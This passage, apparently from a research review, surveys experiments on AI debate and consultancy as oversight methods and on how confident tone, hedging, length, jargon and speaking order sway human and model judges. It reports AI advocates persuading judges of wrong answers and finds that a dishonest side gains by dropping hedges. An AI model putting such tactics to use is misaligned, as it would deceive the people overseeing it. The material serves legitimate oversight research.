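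In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the debate too soon, after one round, before either side could answer the other. Confident opening arguments may have encouraged this, but nobody has checked.

### More persuasive advocates

If judges fall for persuasive writing, they might make more mistakes as the advocates become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this, defining persuasiveness as how often an advocate wins, whether it is right or wrong. To make a model more persuasive without training it, they had it write several versions of each argument, often 16. A second model, which had not seen the story, then picked the version it rated most likely to persuade the judge. In some cases they also had a model criticise the draft, then revised it in response.

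They entered 20 debaters in a tournament and gave each an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The researchers rated each debater separately for right and wrong answers, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Nearly every debater did better when arguing for the right answer, and the advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, the model judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models.

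In consultancy, by contrast, wrong consultants improved more than right ones as Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, and the judge's accuracy fell. They suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so their deception had more room to improve. But the same kinds of models took part in the debates, so the difference presumably came from having an opponent. A consultant's most persuasive argument can leave out a passage that damages its case, which an opponent in a debate could easily point out.

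Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with human advocates, who were more skilled. In debate, judges' accuracy was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with human advocates. In consultancy, it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with human advocates. However, GPT-4 and the human advocates differed in many ways besides skill.

These results are reassuring about debate, but they may not apply to an advocate who becomes more persuasive through style. The strongest debaters in the tournament quoted the story at greater length and invented fewer quotations. The researchers also imposed word limits, because their model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. In a separate tournament, they told the debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and the ones that wrote more got higher ratings.

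Arguments that persuade a model may not persuade a person. Khan and colleagues showed people debates by two weaker models, rated 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the model in the main test. As the theory predicts, the human judges did worse with both than with the stronger model. But they did about equally badly with each, although the models' ratings implied that the higher-rated one should beat the other 69% of the time.

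### Judges with beliefs of their own

The judges of the short stories began with no opinion about the answer, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covered a subject on which people had strong opinions. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether surgical masks block more aerosols than homemade cloth ones. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, made the arguments and could cite sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

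Their counts also show how well judges told right consultants from wrong ones. The table gives the share of judges who agreed with the consultant's position before and after the session.

| Consultant's position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% | +22 points |
| Wrong | 39% | 63% | +24 points |

The consultancy made judges more trusting but no better at telling right consultants from wrong ones, since wrong consultants gained about as much agreement as right ones. Judges were still more likely to agree with a right consultant, but only because they had been more likely to agree at the start.

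The advocates appear to have made few emotional appeals. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which appeared in 67% to 68% of debates. Telling stories, building rapport and encouraging empathy were rare. These categories describe what advocates argued but not their tone, which could have been hesitant or very assured.

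Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Participants first said which of two statements they believed, and the researchers kept the number who were right about the general topic roughly equal to the number who were wrong. The advocate was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Of the 80 who took part in a consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

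The consultant changed many people's minds, in both directions about equally, while debate mostly corrected errors. But debate's advantage is less secure than those counts suggest. The debate group started at only 41.3% accuracy, below chance, and ended at 57.6%, while the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final gap of about nine points could easily arise by chance in groups of this size, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started out unusually wrong. People in the debate group who began with a false belief about the general topic went from 20% to 44% accuracy on the specific statement, so most still got it wrong after reading the correct case.

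### How sure the judges became

Carro and colleagues asked human judges to rate their confidence each time they chose a statement. They also had some of them discuss the debate with other judges before making a final choice.

| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
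| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Discussed a debate they had already read | 63.0% | 62.2% | 65.8 | 71.1 |

Consultancy raised judges' confidence the most but did not improve their accuracy. Discussion among judges had the same effect to a smaller degree. To an overseer who looked only at the judges' confidence, consultancy would seem to work better than debate.

Rahman and colleagues found something similar among judges who began with the wrong answer and kept it. Among those with mainstream views on COVID-19, confidence in the wrong answer rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate. By their counts, judges kept a wrong answer in 48 consultancies, and in 39 of these the consultant had argued for that answer. Anyone would reasonably become surer after hearing an apparent expert agree and cite sources, so the rise can be explained without assuming that style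 swayed the judges. Confidence rose less after debate, presumably because the judge also heard the case for the right answer.

These judges were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true (1 or 0). A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%. Confidence ratings are not quite probabilities, which may make the scores look worse than they should. Michael and colleagues likewise found judges overconfident after human consultancy, and Khan and colleagues found that people were slightly underconfident after debate.

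An overseer could use only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Khan and colleagues tested this on debates that people had read as finished transcripts. Dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Carro and colleagues applied the same cutoff to their own debates, and accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Even people who felt sure were wrong about a quarter of the time in these debates, which covered unfamiliar science and gave them no verified quotations to rely on. Confident verdicts could become even less reliable if advocates learned to make judges feel confident, but none of the advocates in either experiment had trained against the people judging them.

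### Model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models. The models had probably read about many of the subjects debated in training, and most started out far more accurate than people.

| Model judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
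| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. But all three small models at the bottom of the table did worse after reading a debate than before.

Many of the small models' mistakes came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. The words were the same in both orders, so only the presentation can explain the difference. The order made little difference to the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study, or to Claude Sonnet 4.

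Claude seems to have deferred to consultants. In some tests, the researchers instructed it beforehand to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. After a consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. We would expect both changes from a judge who gives some weight to whatever the advocate says. Unlike people, Claude also became less confident, even when its accuracy improved.

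Other researchers had better results with model judges. Debate helped Khan and colleagues' model judges a great deal, and Rahman and colleagues' did better with debate than with consultancy. When GPT-4o judges in the Rahman study were given personas modelled on the human participants, they reached 78.5% accuracy in debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps a model most when it supplies information the model lacks. A judge who hasn't read a story needs the quotations, while a model that already knows the answer can only be confirmed in it or persuaded to abandon it.

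A model judge's high confidence is a weak safeguard against error. Khan and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo overconfident after both debate and consultancy. In some cases it changed its verdict when they swapped the two answers, yet was more than 98% confident both times.

### Panels of judges

Several judges may be better than one if they make different mistakes. Using data they already had, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took the majority of each group's individual answers. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident judges' answers were given more weight.

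Majority voting exaggerates individual judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When judges are right 46% of the time, the majority is right 44% of the time, and when they are right 58% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time. The results here were close to this. By the researchers' counts, the individuals in these groups gained about 13 points from the debate, and their majority votes gained 19.

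Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98% when they pooled the votes of up to six judges per question, weighted by confidence. They could not tell whether accuracy rose because the judges made different mistakes or because the debaters did.

The formula assumes that judges make errors independently, which would not be true if they shared a weakness for a style cue. If all three judges believe whichever side sounds surer, they will all be wrong about the same debates, and a vote will not help. Carro and colleagues saw a version of this problem in panels of three copies of Claude instructed to hold differing beliefs. Voting did not significantly improve the panels' accuracy, and going from three judges to seven did not help either.

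When the copies had to agree, letting them talk to each other lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer or failed to reach agreement. When they did not have to agree, copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and those in the majority 8.2%. Among copies in the minority, those with a true belief were more confident than those with a false one. Yet they also seemed more likely to give in, although this difference was not statistically significant. The copies appear to have followed the majority more than confidence or evidence.

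Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Discussion after a debate didn't improve people's judgments, but it still made them more confident.

### Style and evidence in the same speech

The side that sounds surer could win most of the recorded debates even if its tone had no effect on judges, because it may also be correct more often. Counting its wins could therefore give the wrong answer about whether tone sways judges. Suppose the correct side sounds surer in 80% of debates, and a judge who ignores tone picks the correct side 85% of the time. The surer side then wins 71% of debates (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15).

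In that example, comparing correct advocates only with other correct advocates, and wrong ones only with wrong ones, would solve the problem, because the judge picks the correct side 85% of the time whether or not it sounds surer. Real debates are harder to analyze because advocates for the correct answer differ in how much good evidence they have found. A debater who has found the sentence about the ashamed sailors has reason to sound sure, and will probably also write a longer and clearer speech. That debater will win more often than one who is also right but has found only the falling gauge. A researcher who matched the two on correctness alone would mistake the effect of the quotation for an effect of tone.

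A researcher reading the transcript can just as easily make the reverse mistake, counting a weak passage as good evidence because an advocate quoted it skilfully. To tell strong evidence from skilful presentation, the researcher would need ratings of the evidence in each speech that don't depend on how it is presented. But the raters would have read the same prose as the judge and might be influenced in the same way.

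## Experiments that vary style: human judges

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by presenting the same case in two styles, each to different judges. If the evidence is the same in both versions, style must explain any difference in the verdicts. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) tried this with people judging debates. In most of the other experiments, people rated single answers from a chatbot with no opponent.

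### Adding a device to one side of a debate

Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges read only the debate, not the story. In the necklace story, the thief is a guest named Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

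A language model wrote all six speeches. Each side first recounted the facts that suited it, then made its accusation and replied to the other side. After producing a plain debate for each story, the researchers picked one side and had the model rewrite that side's accusation and reply using a persuasive device. They left the other four speeches unchanged.

There were four devices. Two were extra length and jargon. The third was anchoring, which keeps bringing the judge back to one early fact. The last was fallacious reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim. In an example of jargon that the researchers gave the model, a discrepancy in a witness's account became "a localized temporal inconsistency". They made two versions for each device and side, which came to 17 debates per story and 68 in all:

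4 stories × (1 plain debate + 4 devices × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68

The researchers recruited 400 people online and dropped 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. That left 369 people, of whom 72 judged a plain debate and 297 judged a rewritten one. Each person earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the culprit.

### How far the devices moved verdicts

Call the side that speaks first A and the other side B. Liu and colleagues fitted this model to the verdicts:

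log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

X is 1 when A has the device, −1 when B has it, and 0 in a plain debate. The constant α reflects how much judges favour A anyway, and β reflects the pull of the device. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability, so the shift towards the side with the device is:

½ × [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

Suppose α is 0, meaning that judges have no other reason to prefer either side, and β is 0.35. Judges then choose A 58.7% of the time when A has the device and 41.3% of the time when B has it. Half the difference is about 8.7 percentage points. The formula halves the difference because moving the device from B to A both removes it from B and adds it to A.

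The real estimates were close to this example, except that judges also favoured the first speaker (α was 0.45 and β was 0.37). These estimates produce the 8.6-point shift reported earlier. In other words, the side with the device won 59% of verdicts in the rewritten debates, and it would have won about 50% if the devices had no effect.

This effect did not show up in average accuracy. By the researchers' counts, judges were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the rewritten debates. But the researchers planned for about half the judges of rewritten debates to see the device on each side. If that happened, the same counts imply that accuracy was about 60% when the debater accusing the real culprit had the device and 43% when the other debater did.

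The separate estimates are much less certain, because each comes from only 72 to 76 judges.

| Device | What the rewritten speeches did | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Added a second reason, with facts and an explanation | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
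| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four estimates is statistically significant alone, and they do not differ detectably from one another (p = 0.96), so their ranking means very little. Only length and jargon are style cues. Their effects average about 9 points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way if we treat the two estimates as independent. This is some evidence that style sways judges, but it is weaker than the pooled result suggests.

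The pooled figure also averages over a large difference between the two speakers. In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. That fell slightly, to 66.9%, when the first speaker had a device, and to 49.7% when the second speaker had one. Taken at face value, the devices helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all.

This may be partly luck. With only 72 judges, the plain figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the researchers' model estimates it at 61%. Or the first speaker may already have won over most of the judges it could. The 8.6-point figure doesn't depend much on which explanation is right, because it comes mainly from comparing the two kinds of rewritten debate. But a debater who starts using one of these devices won't necessarily gain 8.6 points.

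### The advantage of speaking first

Speaking order seems to have mattered more than any of the devices. Judges were more accurate when the culprit's accuser spoke first. The gap was larger in the plain debates (75% accuracy when the accuser spoke first, 32% when the accuser spoke second) than across all debates. Judges also chose the side with the device 67% of the time when that side spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

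Some of the gap may come from differences between the stories, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two. But reader votes give no sign that the first two were easier to solve. On the website that published the stories, readers who had the whole story voted the culprit guilty 82% of the time in the quarterback story and 58% in the necklace story, compared with 66% in the briefcase story and 88% in the trophy story.

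Still, the model may have written a better case for some suspects than for others, which would have made the debates uneven even if the mysteries were balanced. Showing every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, would have settled the matter.

### Judges who noticed the device

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way, and they were poor at telling. Of those who had read a rewritten debate, 55% reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the side with the device, and 11% correctly named the device. Extra length was the easiest device to identify, but only 21% of judges identified it.

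The judges who correctly named the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the device may have led these judges to discount the argument. But the judges answered the questions after giving their verdict, so the verdict could have influenced their answers instead. People are probably less willing to call a side biased when they have just voted for it.

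Noticing the device did not make judges more accurate either. Judges who correctly identified which side used it reached the right verdict 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This isn't surprising, because judges of the plain debates also did little better than chance, and a judge who ignores a distraction still needs good evidence.

Knowing about a bias in advance did not protect judges from it. Judges rated their familiarity with the device on a seven-point scale, and each extra point left the odds of siding with it unchanged (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). Experience of judging debates did not consistently help. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, but with so many comparisons this difference could easily be chance.

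The judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds that a judge had chosen the side with the device, a result that only just reached statistical significance.

Many judges also explained their verdicts in writing, and the researchers sorted 242 of these explanations by the kind of evidence each judge relied on. Judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of that advantage came from the necklace story, where the marks left by Fiona's heels are the crucial clue. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

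Even these judges sided with the device 69% of the time, so paying attention to physical evidence did not clearly protect them. A judge who cites a real clue may have chosen it because one side presented it better.

### Other changes that came with the style

One judge in the necklace debates wrongly chose the colonel, explaining that the side accusing him was more persuasive because it pointed out the large pockets in his baggy suit. That side's speeches were longer because they included a second reason for suspecting the colonel, and in the researchers' notes the suit is part of that reason. The judge therefore seems to have responded to the detail about the pockets rather than the length of the speeches.

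The estimate for length mixes length with evidence. The plan for a plain accusation had three sentences and the plan for a long one had five, and the extra two gave new facts and explained why they mattered. A sensible judge might well give some weight to another relevant fact. Anchoring changed which facts the speech emphasised, and the fallacies changed the reasoning. Jargon is the cleanest test of style, because the model had to keep the same facts and conclusions and change only the language. The estimated effect of jargon was 7.2 points, but the true effect could easily be zero.

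The researchers also screened the debates by having six language models judge both the plain and rewritten versions. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model switched to the side with the device and none switched away from it. Otherwise they had the speeches rewritten and tested again. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or padding would probably have less effect. But selected examples may be more relevant to oversight, since an advocate trained to win will also keep the devices that sway its judge.

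The test was also harder on debate than it needed to be, because the opponent's speeches stayed the same and the opponent never responded to the device. In a real debate, the opponent could tell the judge that an impressive forensic phrase means only that the colonel owns a large coat. That reply might remove much of the effect, or the judge might not care.

Finally, the experiment did not vary how certain the speakers sounded, because the instructions for rewriting forbade any change in certainty. Each side also had to score at least 27 out of 30 on a debating rubric that rewarded clear, fluent and confident writing, which would have made the two sides more alike. Evidence on the effect of expressed confidence has to come from experiments without a debate.

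### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied assertiveness by instructing some language models to answer cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar, and others to answer authoritatively, as if they knew it very well. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Paid raters, who could not see the instructions, marked each response for errors. The researchers checked a subset of the responses themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

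| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 points |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 points |
| Sound authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 points |

(The gaps differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) The raters missed most of the errors even when the model had no instruction about style, and they missed more when it sounded sure. They reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in the cautious responses, and about a tenth as often in the assertive ones. The researchers had asked the raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Perhaps the raters looked up fewer claims when the response sounded authoritative, but nobody recorded their lookups. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, people bought less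 feedback on confident advice.

These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 responses for each kind of instruction and found factual errors in about 6, 12 and 14 of them, respectively. The researchers also knew the hypothesis.

The instruction also changed more than tone. Models told to sound cautious refused to answer 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% without an instruction. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from these comparisons, but the remaining cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so raters may have found the errors more easily.

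Complicated language had no such effect. Raters reported factual errors in 4.4% of responses that used long words and technical terms and in 5.1% of those written as if for a child, not a significant difference. The researchers found fewer errors in the complicated responses, so the raters missed more in the simple ones. This doesn't support the idea that jargon hides mistakes, although a how-to guide in difficult words differs somewhat from an argument that uses jargon to impress a judge.

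An earlier test by the same researchers suggests that raters' general impression of a response can affect their unrelated judgements about it. They sometimes gave raters a response to a different question. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the facts had not changed. If an assertive tone improves the overall impression of a response, it could hide factual errors in a similar way.

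### Stated certainty and length, varied separately

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated tone from length more cleanly. In their main experiment, 179 people read a model's answers to test or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers varied the stated certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and the length. Long explanations were typically around 100 words and short ones about 25 or 30, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. Different people saw the same answer in different styles.

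People gave clearly higher probabilities to answers that sounded surer, and this held for all three models tested. Longer explanations also clearly raised the probabilities people gave.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The extra text raised trust in right and wrong answers alike. Unlike the longer speeches in the debates, these explanations mostly contained nothing people could use, either because the reasons were poor or because the readers couldn't evaluate them.

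People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at this. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants, like many judges who oversee AI, could not have worked out the answers on their own.

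People's reliance on stated certainty is harder to call a mistake. The researchers could read the probability that each model assigned internally to its answer, and it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's ratings did (about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same scale). When they kept only the ratings where the stated certainty happened to match that probability, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Participants had used the words in the same way throughout, but in this subset the words were informative about whether the answer was right.

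None of these answers came from an advocate trying to win, and Steyvers and colleagues did not test whether people become more careful when they know the speaker wants to win.

### The penalty for hedging

An AI may not need to sound especially sure for people to rely on it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI called Marvin for the capitals of obscure countries or look the answer up later. The participants saw only the start of each reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", so they could judge only the wording. They relied on Marvin about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt, but nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it made a plain statement with no sign of either.

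People thus treated a plain statement as a confident one. An advocate can therefore get most of the benefit of sounding confident by leaving out doubts, without using bluster that an opponent could mock.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in four collections of preference data used to train a reward model, which predicts the responses people will prefer. Raters did not favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the responses they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). But they disfavoured expressions of doubt, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, they preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text.

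These are small differences in recorded choices, and nobody varied the hedging while keeping everything else the same. Models may hedge more when their answers are worse, so raters could have been rejecting bad answers. The researchers got a cleaner comparison from the reward model by having it score replies that differed in their opening phrases. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86.

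If only the honest side hedges, debate does not cancel out the effect of hedging on the judge, and a dishonest opponent may benefit just by making plain statements. Telling judges to beware of overconfident speakers would not obviously help, because the dishonest side need not sound overconfident.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people adjust when Marvin's wording becomes unreliable. Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds, saw the full answers, and learned after each round whether they had decided correctly. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one.

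| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in rounds with misleading wording | Good decisions in other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched its accuracy | – | 97% |
| Expressed doubt about five right answers | 66% | 98% |
| Expressed certainty about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |

People recovered from needless doubt but not fully from false certainty, even though Marvin's wording was reliable for the last 30 rounds. After the false certainty, they also relied more often on answers that Marvin had expressed doubt about, all of which were wrong. Five cases of false certainty had apparently made them worse at using both confident and doubtful wording, even though they got feedback after every round.

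### Older results and newer tests

Some of these findings are out of date because the experiments used older models such as GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues found that 47% of the answers in which 2023 models expressed certainty were wrong, but that figure is little guide to current models. The findings about readers' reactions are less likely to have dated, although people who have since used chatbots for years may read their tone differently.

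In most newer experiments, signs of confidence still affect people, but the effects can be small. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a test in which people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics that were labelled as high or low confidence. They rated the high-confidence answers as more accurate (3.77 against 3.62), and they rated correct answers above incorrect ones by the same margin (again 3.77 against 3.62). The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, mainly because people were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

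When these participants learned which answers were correct, their trust fell by 0.57 points if they had seen a high-confidence label and by 0.41 points if they had seen a low-confidence one. Like the backlash against confident witnesses who made a mistake, this larger drop depended on people finding out about the errors.

An adviser's confidence can also make the judge more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people advised by an AI were surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). The kind of explanation made no difference to how sure they were.

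Sounding more confident does not always make an AI more trusted. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which people trusted an AI more, and did better at their task, when it expressed an appropriate amount of uncertainty than when it expressed too little or too much. Raters may therefore dislike only needless hedging. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a case in which people wrongly rejected an AI's confident accusations. People may demand more from a confident speaker who accuses someone. Both sides made accusations in the detective debates, so such a reaction would have affected both.

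Authority is a separate cue from tone, and a label can add it without changing the argument's wording. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people's average trust in the writer of a comment was 3.69 when the label named a human source, 2.93 when it named an AI, and 2.83 when there was no label. That difference is sizeable, given that the source of an argument has no bearing on its logical validity. However, people can trust a commenter more without accepting a bad argument, and a human label differs from the credentials or citations that an advocate might offer.

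In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues added fake references or decorative formatting to one of two answers and compared the votes with those on the unaltered pair. They found that these changes could sway both people and language models, though to varying degrees.

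## Experiments that vary style: model judges

Researchers can show a model judge thousands of pairs of answers and change one phrase at a time, which would cost far too much with people. These experiments are therefore larger and more exact than those on human judges, but their results go out of date faster. Several of the best-known results come from models that have since been replaced, and some cues bias newer judges in the opposite direction.

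### How a bias-injection test works

Suppose a model judge reads the two answers about the ship and correctly picks the one about leaking tanks. A researcher adds an invented reference to the mutiny answer, leaves everything else alone, and asks again. If the judge now picks the mutiny answer, the reference may have changed its verdict. But models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the change may also be chance.

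Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, dealt with this by sending each of 972 unaltered prompts twice. They then sent 13,251 altered versions, most of them from an existing collection of bias tests called CALM. Their measure of bias, the excess, is:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on plain repetition

Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance, and a cue by itself changes 20. Chance will reverse about 2 of those 20 and change about 8 of the other 80, so the researcher sees about 26 changes. Subtracting the 10 expected by chance leaves an excess of 16, which is less than the 20 the cue changes by itself. The measure can understate a cue's effect but doesn't overstate it.

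Whether a cue misleads a judge also depends on which answer has it. Citations mislead a judge that favors them only when the worse answer has one, and a judge that penalizes them only when the better answer does. CALM puts most of its cues on the worse answer, which makes a judge that penalizes them look robust, or even unusually accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore tested citations and padding on both the better and the worse answers.

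In some of these tests, "better" does not mean "correct". For the mathematics and science questions in CALM, both answers are correct and the worse one is only less clear, so a judge that changes its verdict has changed its preference without accepting a false answer.

### Hedging and certainty

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested five judges, all now out of date. They took 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and had GPT-4o add phrases of certainty or doubt to the responses without changing their content. People then checked the edited responses. The judges had to pick the correct response from each pair, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of presenting the pair.

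| Judge | Both plain | Correct one hedged, wrong one plain | Correct one hedged, wrong one certain | Correct one plain, wrong one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% | 96.2% |

All five judges penalised hedging, the weaker ones much more. They also slightly penalised expressions of certainty. A wrong response therefore did best against a hedged correct one when it was stated plainly, without expressions of certainty. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested ranked the styles in the same order.

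In a second test, the judges used a reference answer to decide whether single answers were right. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. It accepted 17.9% of wrong answers when they were plain and 11.4% when they were hedged. Hedging lowered acceptance by 19 percentage points for right answers but only 6.5 for wrong ones, so GPT-4o became worse at telling them apart.

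Nine people did a smaller version of this task and were almost unaffected, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. They had the reference answer too, so they had little reason to go by tone. In the experiments of Zhou and Steyvers, people trusted hedged answers less, but they had nothing to check the answers against. Oddly, tone affected the models' judgments even though they had the reference answer.

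The penalty for hedging could be large enough to make a developer who relied on the judge rank a stronger model below a weaker one. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model to a weaker one 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after Lee and colleagues added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

Newer judges still penalise hedging, at least when reviewing research papers. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored papers that researchers had rewritten to sound more or less confident. Adding hedges to a confident version lowered the scores from all three. Removing the words that strengthened its claims made a significant difference only to Claude's scores. Adding such words to a hesitant version also lowered the scores, perhaps because a paper that is both hesitant and emphatic reads strangely.

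Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a setup closer to a debate, though without rebuttals. One copy of a model explained the true answer to a question neutrally, while another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, with no sign of doubt. A third copy judged between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The five models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions.

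They weighted each error by how sure the judge was:

confidence-weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

A judge that is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and equally sure of every verdict scores 20%. If its confidence is 0.4 when wrong and 0.8 when right, it scores 11% (8 out of 72). The judges were usually less sure when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the two largest models in the test, still stated fairly high confidence when it was wrong.

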